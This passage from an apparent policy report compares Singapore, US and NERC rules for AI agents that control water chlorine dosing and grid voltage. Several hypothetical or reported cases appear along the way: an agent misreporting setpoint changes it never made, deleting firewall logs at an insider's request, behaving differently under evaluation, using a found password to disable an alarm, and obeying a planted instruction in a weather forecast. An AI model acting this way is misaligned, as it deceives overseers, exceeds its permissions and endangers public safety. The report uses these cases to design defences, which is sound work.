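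Much the same would be true of a fixed controller with a programming error, so the gap predates AI agents. It matters more with agents because their errors are harder to foresee and because several plants could be using the same model. If one plant reported a week of unusual dosing, the others might be able to avoid the same problem.

The Act's rules on changes offer a partial remedy. Owners who have given the Commissioner information about their CII must report any material change to its design, configuration, security or operation within 30 days of making it. A change is material if it may affect the system's cybersecurity or the owner's ability to respond to an incident. Connecting an agent that can write setpoints would surely qualify, so CSA should at least learn that the agent exists, even if it never hears about the agent's mistakes.

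### The addendum on securing agentic AI

CSA's advice on agents is in a separate document, an addendum to its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. The agency consulted on a draft from 22 October 2025 to the end of that year. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that CSA announced the final version on 17 June 2026, about six weeks before it issued the Code, and that the addendum's measures are voluntary.

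The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI* (2025) describes two main parts of the addendum. The first is a method for identifying risks based on what an agent can do, for example by mapping its workflow to find where an attacker could exploit a weakness. The second provides practical controls for each stage of the system's development, with worked examples at different levels of autonomy.

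Workflow mapping is the part of the guidance a water works could use most directly. The map would trace information from its entry points, such as the weather forecast or the agent's own notes, to the gate that allows or refuses a command.

Drawing this map makes at least one danger easier to see. An attacker could add a sentence to Monday's weather forecast saying that chlorine should stay low when rain is expected, and the agent could save it as a lesson. If it rained on Thursday, the agent would lower the chlorine because of its own note, and anyone who examined only Thursday's inputs would find nothing wrong. An easy control is to reduce the forecast to numbers before the agent sees it, so that it can't contain written instructions. The danger is also a reason for an engineer to review new lessons before the agent uses them.

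The appropriate controls also depend on how much the agent can do alone. If it only advises, the main risk is a persuasive but wrong suggestion, so the operator needs to see the readings it is based on. If it acts after approval, the operator must see the exact command, not just the agent's summary of it. If it acts alone, the works has to rely on the gate.

The worked cases that CSA named at the consultation were all office systems: coding assistants, automated client onboarding and automated fraud detection. The coding assistant is the most relevant to a plant, since an agent that edits a pump's controller logic is also a coding assistant. The other two are less relevant because a bank can release a wrongly frozen payment an hour later, while a waterworks can't recall water that has already left the reservoir. The office cases also give no practice in two problems that plants face: a plant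 can test a new agent only so far on live equipment, and it may not be able to switch the agent off in the middle of an operation without a plan for who takes over.

The addendum doesn't amend the Code, so an owner who adopts every control in it can still breach a binding clause. With the hosted agent, for example, mapping the workflow doesn't change the direction in which clause 10.2.1 lets data flow. The Code also doesn't require owners to read the addendum. But the addendum can still help with a change request or waiver application, which must explain what could go wrong and what would prevent it. For an agent, the workflow map provides a good part of that explanation.

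## CISA's guidance on AI in operational technology and on AI agents

Singapore's Code binds the operators it covers, whereas the US cyber security agency, CISA, has offered advice on running AI, written with agencies from allied countries. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025; "the OT principles") deals directly with AI in plants and comes from nine agencies in seven countries. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* ("the agentic guidance"), which ASD's ACSC, CISA and four other agencies published in May 2026, deals with AI agents, mainly in IT systems.

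### What CISA can require

Neither document binds a private operator. The OT principles end with a disclaimer that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary", which fits CISA's legal role. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, CISA leads and coordinates voluntary partnerships between government and industry in 16 sectors. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, so results often depend on whether they are willing and able to invest in resilience and report breaches quickly.

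CISA does have some binding powers. It can issue directives to federal civilian agencies, and an industry coalition has asked it to write one for OT that those agencies own. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* describes a rule on reporting cyber incidents that CISA has proposed under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA, which covers all 16 sectors. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the final version was still waiting for White House review on 10 November 2026. The rule could require a water utility to report an incident, but it would not require the utility to follow either document on AI. Other US bodies write binding security rules for particular sectors, including shipping and the power grid.

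Voluntary advice has had limited success with problems much simpler than AI. Attackers recently hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that much of the affected equipment should never have been connected to the internet, or had a default password or no password. A utility that hasn't changed a default password is unlikely to work through 25 pages of guidance on AI. Still, the guidance could matter after an accident, when a court or an insurer asks what a careful operator would have done.

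### The four principles

The OT principles run from deciding whether to use AI at all to recovering when it fails:

1. Understand AI. Staff should know how AI fails and who is responsible for it at each stage, and be able to check its output against other sensors or their own senses.
2. Consider AI use in the OT domain. The operator should ask whether established technology would do the job, then deal with data security, vendors and integration.
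3. Establish governance and assurance. Someone must own the AI's decisions, and the AI should pass tests away from the live plant before it runs there.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices. The operator should monitor the AI, keep people involved in important decisions and plan for its failure.

In the worked example for the second principle, an imaginary company wants AI to predict a generator's failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, it sets targets (25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs) and conditions, such as a cap on network traffic and few false alarms. The main risk it lists is replacing equipment too early.

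The procedure is sensible, but the example is an easy case. The document's other detailed example, on monitoring, is also about predictive maintenance and uses an AI system that can only read plant data. Neither example helps much with an agent that changes setpoints, whose mistakes affect customers' water rather than a maintenance budget. The water works could still use the procedure, and might find, for instance, that pumping on a fixed schedule at night, when electricity is cheap, achieves most of the saving without an agent.

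CISA and its partners also list what operators should demand from vendors. A vendor should disclose where it hosts its models and warn customers if it finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The operator should be able to switch AI features off, and should ask whether the product can run without a constant internet connection. The list does not include advance notice of new model versions, so an operator that wants it would have to add it to the contract.

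### Where the Purdue levels leave an agent

The agencies generally place predictive models at Purdue levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, and they give examples of what AI might do at each level. Field devices at level 0 supply training data. At level 1, small pre-trained models may help maintain a known safe state. Models at level 2 look for early signs of faults and alert operators, and those at level 3 predict maintenance needs or make recommendations. The table names AI agents only at levels 4 and 5, where they improve business processes.

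So the only examples close to controlling equipment are the small models at level 1. No example in the table has an LLM writing a setpoint. The imaginary works runs its LLM outside the plant, as the table suggests, but lets it write to the SCADA server at level 2, a use the table doesn't cover. The agencies present the table's entries as examples of established and potential uses, so the omission isn't a ban, but it suggests that they weren't picturing an agent like this one.

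### Inventory, logs and one-way data

CISA and its partners ask operators to inventory their AI components and whatever relies on them. Listing what relies on them is easy to skip but probably more useful. At the works, that list would include the two controllers that receive setpoints from the agent and any alarm or report that uses its output. Staff would then know what else to check if the agent misbehaves. If the list grew from two entries to ten over a couple of years, engineers would also see that the agent is no longer optional.

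The guidance recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity. If the agent shared the operator's login, the log would attribute its decisions to the operator. If it shared the SCADA server's account, nobody could tell its commands from those of a scheduled script. When the agent acts only after approval, the log needs to identify both the agent that proposed the command and the person who approved it.

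The agencies prefer designs that push readings out of the OT network, so that the AI never has standing access to it. A model on the vendor's computers can then receive chlorine readings every five minutes without giving an intruder a permanent route to the pumps. The model can't send a setpoint back, as under Singapore's one-way rule.

Still, the advice seems slightly less strict than that rule, because the agencies object to persistent inbound access, not to every inbound message. The works could have the agent leave its proposed setpoints in a buffer between the office and plant networks. Every five minutes the gate would open a brief connection, collect two numbers, check them and disconnect. The agencies want new connection paths to be approved and routed through the plant's existing buffer zone, and this design could meet both conditions. But they describe only data leaving the plant,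 so it is unclear whether they would accept it. The design also would not stop an intruder at the vendor from nudging the chlorine setpoint within the approved range.

### Safe thresholds and a way back

The OT principles call for two kinds of threshold. One defines safe behaviour for the equipment, like the chlorine range that the gate enforces. The other determines when the plant should stop using the AI and return to conventional automation or manual control. The works might switch back when the two chlorine sensors disagree, or when the gate has blocked three commands in an hour.

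When triggered, the fallback should return each setpoint to a value that engineers have chosen in advance, say 0.55 for chlorine. This would be safer than only stopping the agent, because the ordinary controllers would keep holding its last setpoints, and the last chlorine setpoint might be 0.40 on the afternoon before a storm. The gate's hourly limit should not apply to the return, since it would add a delay of about an hour.

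Manual control may be a less reliable fallback than expected. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode manual skills further. The works is in a better position than many plants because its ordinary controllers can run without the agent, but someone still has to choose their setpoints. Running without the agent for one day a month would keep operators in practice and show whether the fallback works.

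The agencies also want operators to compare an AI system's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a separate AI fault detector at the works checks the sensors every five minutes, or 8,640 times in a 30-day month, and wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of normal readings. It would raise about nine false alarms a month. If there is one real fault a month and the detector catches it, nine alarms in ten are still false, and staff could easily start ignoring the alarms.

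### Advice, active control and edits to controller logic

CISA and its partners treat AI differently depending on how directly it affects the process. For more passive systems, they suggest handling the AI's recommendations through the plant's existing change management. If the works' agent recommends a new pump or a wider chlorine range, an engineer raises a change request, which goes through the usual review. The existing process is probably adequate for this, because the agent acts much like a consultant. Setpoint changes within the approved range would still need no request.

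CISA's guidance is more cautious about AI that directly influences control, since problems can escalate before operators notice. It recommends limiting such control when no human is in the loop, because of safety risks and delays in the AI's response. Where AI actively updates control logic, the guidance recommends using safety thresholds, alternative sensors or state changes to create extra points where a person can intervene.

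The document does not spell out what these would look like. At the works, they might operate as follows if the agent could rewrite the pump controller's program:

- A new program that would start a pump more than six times an hour, a limit set by the engineers, waits for an engineer's approval.
- An independent level sensor in the reservoir pauses the new program if its reading differs from the one the controller uses.
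- The controller accepts a new program only after someone turns its physical key out of the "Run" position.

The key is the strongest of the three because the agent cannot turn it. But requiring a person to turn it for every edit removes most of the benefit of letting the agent edit logic by itself. That seems acceptable, since plants edit logic far less often than they change setpoints.

The agencies give less attention to replaced models and reworded prompts. They ask for operating bounds that can detect AI drift and "model changes that impact safety and performance". These bounds would help catch a model that a vendor replaced without notice, but only after it had started to affect the plant. The agencies also tell operators to keep refining models with new plant data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. Each refined model is a change to the agent, so this advice adds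 to the work of change control. Operators could manage the 12 reviews a year that monthly updates would require, but not daily reviews for a model that learned every day.

### Is choosing a chlorine setpoint a safety decision?

The agencies warn against letting LLMs make safety decisions because of concerns about reliability, including AI's tendency to produce plausible but false information. How much this warning restricts the works' agent depends on what counts as a safety decision.

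The agencies define safety as physical safety, and their examples of OT that can harm people include systems that deliver chemical agents. Chlorine dosing appears to qualify, and if it does, the LLM should not choose the setpoint, even if an operator approves each command.

If every value from 0.40 to 0.70 is safe in every condition the plant will meet, the works can reasonably say that its engineers made the safety decision when they approved the range, and that the agent only looks for the cheapest safe value. But if 0.40 is safe on an ordinary day and too low after heavy rain, the agent decides whether the water is safe whenever it reads the forecast. The works would then need either a narrower range or a fixed rule in the gate that raises the minimum when the river is dirty.

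A standard would normally help settle such questions, but OT lacks AI standards. CISA and its partners concede that AI may not meet the safety standards plants require, and they leave open whether current techniques for explaining an AI's decisions are adequate for OT. They point operators to three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, but all three are about securing AI against attack, so for now an operator has to write its own test for whether an agent doses water safely.

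### The five risk groups in the agentic guidance

The May 2026 guidance is the first from the Five Eyes countries specifically on agentic AI, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). It sorts the risks into five groups, which NSA (2026) also summarises. The last column applies each group to the imaginary works.

| Risk group | What goes wrong | At the works |
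|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, so a single compromise does more damage | An attacker takes over the weather tool and uses the agent's account to move a setpoint |
| Design and configuration | Insecure set-up leaves an opening | The gate checks permission only at login, so access withdrawn at noon still works at 3 p.m. |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | Told to reduce pump starts, the agent lets the reservoir run low before a hot weekend |
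| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | A sub-agent invents a missing reading and the main agent acts on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | After a day of low chlorine, staff can't tell whether a forecast, a saved note or the model caused it |

In a scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, a company lets an agent install software patches and gives it broad write access to files. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. Better wording in the prompt might have helped, but removing the agent's permission to delete logs would have worked regardless of the request.

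### Privileges and identity

The agencies therefore advise giving an agent the least access it needs, checking its permission at every request, and using short-lived credentials for high-impact actions. Software can easily make 288 checks a day, whereas having a person review every request would be impractical. An agent should never be able to raise its own privileges.

They also recommend separating roles such as reading and acting. At the works, the component that fetches the weather forecast would have no credentials for the SCADA server. An attacker who took over that component could still mislead the agent with a false forecast, but could not send commands to the server directly.

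Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a trusted registry, which serves as an asset inventory. The operator periodically compares the registry with the agents actually running and refuses access to any that are missing from it. A sub-agent that the works' agent created overnight could not log in to the gate until someone registered it.

Several other measures help with the problem of noticing when an agent has changed:

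- For the model and its software, the agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code.
- For the prompt, integrity checks show whether anyone has altered the task definition or its constraints.
- For tools, the operator keeps a list of approved tools and versions.
- For memory, the operator monitors what the agent reads and writes.

Together these measures cover most of the agent edits that a conventional inventory would miss. They could also help with a hosted model if the vendor agreed to provide the proof, though proof that a model is unchanged doesn't show that it doses well. Memory remains the weak point, because monitoring can record a bad lesson, but that helps only if somebody reads the record before the agent uses the lesson.

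### Staged deployment and monitoring

ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to give agents little access and autonomy at first, expand both as the agents pass evaluations, and withdraw them after failures. The works' three levels of authority would be natural stages for this expansion. The agent might give advice for three months, including at least one storm, before it could send any commands.

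A cautious works would also return each new model to the advisory stage. If the vendor of a hosted agent replaced the model every four months and each replacement spent three months giving advice, the agent could act on its own for only one month in four. The works would then have a strong reason to prefer a vendor that keeps versions running for years.

The agencies warn that LLM agents may behave differently during evaluation, which is one reason live stages matter. Replaying 200 recorded days, the test suggested earlier for a new version, is less convincing if the model can tell that the days are recordings. An agent giving advice on today's water faces real conditions, although it might still behave differently once it had control.

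Besides recording inputs and outputs, the agencies advise operators to compare the agent's current goal with the approved one before it acts, and to check that its reports match its actions. The second check would have been useful in the industrial air-drying trial described earlier, where an agent reported setpoint changes it had never made. The agencies also recommend using several independent monitoring systems and denying monitored agents write access to logs.

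A human should approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse, and the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Lowering the chlorine arguably qualifies, since the works can't recall under-treated water.

### Low-risk tasks only

The agentic guidance focuses on IT environments and limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It refers readers to the OT principles for governance in plants. A water treatment plant that let an LLM agent control chlorine would break the low-risk limit, even if it followed the rest of the agentic guidance.

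In announcing the guidance, CISA (2026) recommends against giving agents broad or unrestricted access but leaves out the advice to keep them to low-risk tasks. In much of the guidance, the agencies also seem to expect that some organisations will use agents for riskier tasks. For example, they recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and human approval as well when the stakes are high. This may be realistic. The agencies present their caution as temporary, lasting until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, but they give no test for deciding when that has happened.

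### Existing frameworks and human governance

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise securing AI within existing frameworks, as IT systems are, yet doubt that governance built for humans always suits agents. Both positions can be right, but operators then need to know which of their existing controls still work for agents.

Controls that restrict what software can reach work well on AI agents too. A firewall, a one-way data link or a limit in the gate has the same effect whether the command comes from a person, a script or an LLM. Existing defences also remain useful against attackers' agents. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that attackers use agents to work faster and on a larger scale, but with the same techniques and against the same vulnerabilities as before.

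Controls that depend on human judgement or responsibility transfer less well to agents. An operator who signs for a change can explain it later and may lose a job over it. An agent's signature provides neither safeguard, so a named person has to remain answerable. Two-person approval is another example. If two people each miss 5% of bad commands, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 0.25%. Two agents running the same model may well miss the same commands, which would leave the figure near 5%. The recommendation to use several agents as approvers would be stronger if it required different models, or at least a check that doesn't use an LLM.

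The claim that AI systems are IT systems is also less helpful in a plant, where ordinary IT practice can be dangerous, which is why separate OT guidance exists. The OT principles are better on this point because they advise operators to integrate AI as they would any new OT system, including by testing how it affects safety.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) builds on existing incident-response frameworks but says that highly capable agents raise "novel considerations". It is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its most useful addition is the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. If an agent found an engineer's password and switched off an alarm, that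 would fit the definition, but its status under Singapore's Act is unclear. If an agent underdosed the water because of a faulty sensor, while staying within its permissions, that would probably fall under neither the definition nor the Act.

The agencies' most promising suggestion for plants may be System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that looks for hazards in the interactions between components as well as in individual faults. Engineers take each control action and ask when it would be dangerous to perform it, omit it, or perform it at the wrong time or for too long. For "lower the chlorine setpoint", they would soon consider an agent that acts on Monday's forecast after a storm arrives on Tuesday. Engineers ask the same questions whether a human, a fixed controller or an agent performs the action, so the method doesn't depend on governance designed for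 people.

### The water-works agent under both documents

| Level of authority | OT principles | Agentic guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Fits, even with a hosted model | Fits for pumping if the data is not sensitive; doubtful for chlorine |
| Acts after approval | Fits for pumping if the return path is acceptable; doubtful for chlorine | Arguable for pumping; outside the advice for chlorine |
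| Acts alone within limits | Discouraged for pumping; probably ruled out for chlorine | Outside the advice |

**Advice.** An agent that only advises operators matches the agencies' examples of AI that supports operators' decisions, and a one-way data link is enough for it. An LLM can still give the operator a convincing but false reason to lower the chlorine, so the screen should show the sensor readings next to the suggestion. The vendor also receives data about the plant. CISA and its partners warn that process measurements can reveal patterns of activity, and that network diagrams and safety information have lasting value to attackers. The plant should send only the readings the agent needs and keep diagrams and alarm settings out of its prompt and memory.

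**Action after approval.** Even when an operator approves each action, the risk depends partly on the task. Approval alone does not make chlorine dosing low-risk, particularly if the commands come too often for the operator to check. An agent that proposes a pumping plan twice a day is easier to justify, because the operator can compare the plan with the reservoir level and the forecast, and usually has hours to correct a poor one.

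**Action within limits.** The two documents differ most here. The OT principles limit active control but don't ban it, so a waterworks with a tested gate, independent sensors and a reliable fallback could argue that its limits are enough to let an agent control pumping. The agentic guidance allows this only if pumping counts as low-risk, which is hard to defend for a reservoir that supplies a town and its fire hydrants.

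Replacing the LLM with a small learned controller would improve the works' position under the guidance. A frozen model on the plant's own hardware resembles the level 1 examples in the OT principles, needs no return path from a vendor and falls outside the main focus of the agentic guidance. The controller would still need the gate and the fallback, and it could not read a written storm warning. The works could use an LLM to read those warnings and advise the operator, without giving it access to the setpoints.

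## The NERC standards for the North American power grid

CISA's advice on AI is voluntary, but the companies that run the North American power grid must also follow binding security rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, publishes these rules as the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The standards have no rules for AI. They define a change more precisely than the codes discussed so far, by listing five items to record for each computer, but an agent can change a great deal without affecting any of them.

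### Who writes, approves and enforces them

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one organisation to develop mandatory standards, and FERC chose NERC, as FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains. Anyone with a legitimate interest in the grid can take part in the drafting, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standards* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. Stakeholders then vote on the text, NERC's board adopts it, and FERC decides whether to approve it. Power companies therefore have a large say in the rules that bind them, which helps keep the rules practical but can make them slow to change.

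Under FERC's oversight, NERC and its six regional bodies audit companies and can fine them. FERC can also enforce a standard itself. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. Canadian provinces adopt the standards separately, sometimes with later effective dates.

The main standards for an agent are these:

| Standard | Subject | Version in force, December 2026 | Approved successor |
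|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Rating systems by their effect on the grid | 5.1a | 8 |
| CIP-003 | Policies, and most rules for low-impact systems | 9 | 10, then 11 |
| CIP-004 | Staff checks, training and access | 7 | 8 |
| CIP-005 | Network perimeter and remote access | 7 | 8 |
| CIP-007 | Ports, patches, accounts and logs | 6 | 7.1 |
| CIP-008 | Incident reporting | 6 | 7.1 |
| CIP-010 | Baselines and changes | 4 | 5 |
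| CIP-013 | Suppliers | 2 | 3 |

FERC approved the successors in March 2026. The main order took effect on 26 May 2026, and the standards become mandatory on the first day of the first calendar quarter that falls 24 months after that date, which works out to 1 July 2028. IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) also gives 1 July 2028, but Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028. CIP-003-11 becomes mandatory a year after the others. Companies have been able to switch early since 26 November 2026 by notifying their regional body, so a few may already be using the new versions.

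### Classifying an agent by its effect within 15 minutes

The CIP standards don't cover water works, so this section's example is a similar agent in a power company's control centre. Every minute it reads the voltages on a 345-kilovolt network. It can then switch capacitor banks, which raise the voltage, and change the voltage setpoints of nearby power stations. A gate blocks commands outside an approved range. The LLM runs on the company's own server in the control centre.

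Under CIP-002, a device is in scope if its failure or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. Having spare equipment doesn't take a device out of scope. Companies group these devices into systems and rate each system as high, medium or low impact. The voltage agent can switch equipment within seconds, so it is clearly in scope, and in a large control centre its system would be high impact.

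An agent that only advises is harder to classify. Tom Alrich, a long-time blogger on the CIP standards, argues in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that an advisory LLM has no effect within 15 minutes, so none of the CIP requirements apply to it. That is probably true of a model that helps plan next week's maintenance. But if an agent recommends switching off a line and the operator does so two minutes later, bad advice would affect the grid well within that limit. NERC's guidance on CIP-002 lists situational awareness, including alarms, among the services that can bring a system into scope.

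*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes a use close to that line, in which machine learning gives operators real-time recommendations to help them decide faster at critical moments. The argument for leaving such a tool out of scope weakens as operators depend on it more for urgent decisions.

Many agents could fall outside the stricter rules because they would run at low-impact sites. A single power station generally needs at least 1,500 megawatts of capacity to count as medium impact on size alone, and most wind, solar and battery sites are far smaller. CIP-010 exempts companies that have only low-impact systems. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) states that most of the OT running the grid is now outside the medium and high ratings, and that coordinated attacks on many small sites could together have a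 large effect. A faulty agent used at several small sites could presumably have a similar effect without an attacker. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) describes new requirements in CIP-003-9 on vendors' remote access to low-impact sites. These took effect in April 2026 and would at least cover a vendor's connection to an agent.

### Access, network links and suppliers

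Under CIP-004, a company must confirm a person's identity, check seven years of their criminal history and train them before giving them electronic access to a high-impact system. It must repeat the check at least every seven years and the training at least every 15 months. When an employee leaves, the company must remove their remote access within 24 hours.

An agent has no criminal record to check, so the company would have to treat it as software with an account and check the staff who administer it. Alrich reports that some well-known people in grid security want to let agents qualify for access as people do, an idea Alrich firmly opposes. Even someone who trusts AI more has a practical reason to agree with Alrich. A background check is useful because the person who passed it will still be the same person next year, but a vendor may replace an agent's model next month.

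CIP-004's checks also don't cover the vendor's engineers if they train the model but never have access to the control centre, even though their work affects every command. The same is true of any supplier's programmers, but a new model can change far more of a system's behaviour at once than a typical software update.

CIP-005 requires companies to put high- and medium-impact systems on routable networks behind an electronic perimeter and to have a reason for each connection they allow through. Remote users must connect through an intermediate computer, with encryption and multi-factor authentication. But the current definition of interactive remote access refers to a person and excludes communication between machines. An agent outside the perimeter could therefore connect without a second factor, though its traffic would still have to pass the access point. Companies must also be able to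 see and cut off vendors' remote sessions, including those between machines, so they could disconnect a vendor's agent quickly.

CIP-007 requires companies to close network ports they don't need and to check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install a patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk in some other way. Suppose an AI agent's vendor releases a new model that is better at ignoring instructions hidden in data. If that counts as a security patch, the company may have about two months to decide whether to install it, and the new model could also change how the agent controls voltage. Writing a plan instead would give the company more time to test the model.

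CIP-013 requires companies to have a plan for managing risks from vendors, including how vendors report incidents and known vulnerabilities. The plan does not have to require vendors to disclose that they have retrained a model. CIP-010 also requires companies to check, before installing software, that it comes from the right source and has not been altered. For a model, this check shows only that the company received the file the vendor sent.

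Hosted agents face a more basic obstacle because the existing standards assume that companies own and control their critical hardware, as Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains. If an LLM on a vendor's servers could send commands directly, those servers would affect the grid within 15 minutes and would seem to need the same perimeter, patch records and staff checks as the control centre. A power company could hardly provide these for a cloud provider's building, so direct control by a hosted LLM looks close to impossible for now on high- and medium-impact systems.

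### The five items in a baseline

FERC describes the CIP standards as results-based, leaving each company to choose its technology and methods. CIP-010-4 is more prescriptive than that suggests. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-4* (2020), a baseline has five elements:

1. The operating system, or the firmware if there is no separate operating system.
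2. Commercial or open-source applications that someone installed intentionally.
3. Custom software.
4. Network ports that other computers can reach.
5. Security patches.

A change to any of them triggers change control. The company must authorise and document the change, work out beforehand which security controls it could affect, and check those controls afterwards. On high-impact systems, it must first test the change, usually away from the live system. It has 30 days after completing the change to update the baseline. It must also check high-impact systems for unauthorised baseline changes at least every 35 days.

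Whether an edit to the voltage agent triggers this process depends on the type of edit, and sometimes on how the vendor packages it. The answers below are interpretations, because the standard was written for ordinary software.

| Edit | Does a listed item change? |
|---|---|
| New version of the program that runs the model | Yes, application software |
| New model weights, sold as a numbered release | Probably, application software |
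| New weights copied into a data folder | Unclear |
| Reworded prompt | Probably not |
| New tool written as a script | Yes, custom software |
| New tool that opens a network port | Yes, ports |
| Existing tool switched on in a settings menu | Probably not |
| New note in the agent's memory | No |

Model weights, the parameters set in training, are data, and they can change while the program that loads them stays the same. The company could therefore argue that it has only replaced a data file. But if its engineers trained the weights for this network, "custom software" is a reasonable description, because the weights determine what the program does. NERC's rationale, which isn't binding, supports this description by saying that custom software may include scripts written for a company's own purposes.

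The same argument could extend to prompts. An instruction to switch on a capacitor bank whenever the voltage falls below 342 kilovolts does the same job as a short script. An auditor would probably treat the script as part of the baseline and the prompt as a setting, even though the two might have the same effect on the grid.

The company could therefore rewrite the prompt, change the agent's behavior greatly and still pass its next 35-day check, because the check covers only the five items. After a blackout, investigators might also find that the baseline lists every patch on the server but not the instructions the agent was following at the time.

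Part of this is easy to fix. The company could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, the prompt and the list of tools, and treat any difference as a baseline change. This would expose unannounced edits. It wouldn't cover memory, which changes too often, and an agent whose files haven't changed can still respond badly to an unfamiliar situation.

A newer standard, CIP-015-1, covers behaviour, but only on the network. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* contrasts the configuration baseline in CIP-010 with the behavioural baseline used for CIP-015, a record of normal network activity. Monitoring against this behavioural baseline could detect the agent contacting a power station it had never contacted, but probably not the agent switching the usual capacitor bank at the wrong time.

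NERC's operating standards offer better protection against that mistake. VAR-001 requires transmission operators to set voltage schedules, as either a range or a target with a tolerance. TOP-001 forbids them to exceed certain critical limits for longer than a set time of at most 30 minutes. These duties apply whether the last command came from a person, a script or an agent. A company would be wise to have the gate enforce the same voltage range automatically, because a fine after a violation doesn't correct the voltage.

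### What the virtualisation revisions changed

The successor standards adapt the code to technology that its definitions no longer fit. Virtualisation lets one physical machine run several virtual computers, which staff can create, copy or delete in minutes, so a baseline tied to a particular device suits them poorly.

FERC's order approved 11 revised standards, four new definitions and 18 revised definitions. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) explains that companies will have to identify and track virtual computers and the hardware they share, alongside traditional devices. So the asset inventory can now include things that exist only as software, which is a useful precedent for AI agents.

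NERC's *CIP-010-5* also drops the five-item list. Companies must instead authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls" under CIP-005 or CIP-007, such as firewall rules, malware protection or logging. Each company defines which changes qualify.

The revised test sounds better suited to an agent, but it covers only changes to the behaviour of security controls. A new prompt that makes the agent switch capacitor banks twice as often doesn't alter a firewall or a log, so it would probably need no authorisation. Widening the gate's voltage range would probably fall outside the rule too, because the gate checks voltages rather than access to computers. New weights might count as a software update, which NERC gives as an example of a relevant change. The revised test may therefore cover fewer changes to the voltage agent than the awkward list it replaces.

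The new standard is more helpful for an agent that maintains the control centre's computers. It accepts change records that authorise a system to make changes automatically, and logs from systems that correct security settings by themselves. A company could approve an automated patching system once instead of approving each patch. NERC probably had conventional automation in mind, but an AI agent could fit the wording. The standard doesn't limit what the automated system may do, so the company would have to set those limits itself.

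FERC objected to one new phrase. Several requirements apply only "per system capability", meaning a company can use another safeguard if its equipment can't do what the standard requires. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings. Under NERC's proposal, companies would have decided for themselves when the exception applied, without reporting it. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents power companies, and several others supported the phrase because the existing approval process is slow. FERC accepted the phrase but ordered NERC to write clear criteria, collect reports from companies and send FERC an annual summary.

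The 35-day monitoring rule contains this phrase, so a company might invoke it for a sealed AI product whose settings it can't inspect. The company would then have to explain its alternative safeguard to NERC or its regional body. FERC's first annual summary is due in about July 2029, a year after the standards become mandatory, so there may be no national figures on such exceptions until then.

The whole revision will have taken about a decade. NERC circulated an informal draft, at that time numbered *CIP-010-4* (2018), in November 2018. It filed the finished package in July 2024, FERC approved it in March 2026, and companies have until July 2028 to comply. NERC can move faster on a narrow task. In June 2025 it started work on CIP-015-2, an extension of network monitoring that FERC had ordered, and less than a year later it put the text on its board's agenda for adoption (NERC, 2026). Adding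 prompts to a list would be a similarly narrow task. Deciding what counts as a change in an agent's behaviour seems more like the virtualisation revision, because it affects the code's basic concepts.

NERC is also considering a "100-series" of standards for cloud services and other new technology. Companies would choose between the old and new standards for each system. The new ones would cover services as well as equipment, and would set objectives, such as protecting configurations that affect security, instead of prescribing controls. This could eventually allow companies to use a hosted agent and still comply. But they would need evidence from the vendor, such as a record of which model was running, and their contract would have to require the vendor to provide it.

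NERC aims to finish the project by the end of 2027. The virtualisation package will have taken four years from filing to becoming mandatory. If the 100-series also took four years, it would become mandatory at the end of 2031.

### Certified operators and an agent acting alone

Another NERC standard, PER-003, requires transmission operators, balancing authorities (which match supply to demand) and reliability coordinators (which oversee wide areas) to fill their real-time operating positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. People get the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through continuing education. NERC defines a system operator as an individual, so an AI agent can't hold the certificate or fill the position, even if it could pass the exam.

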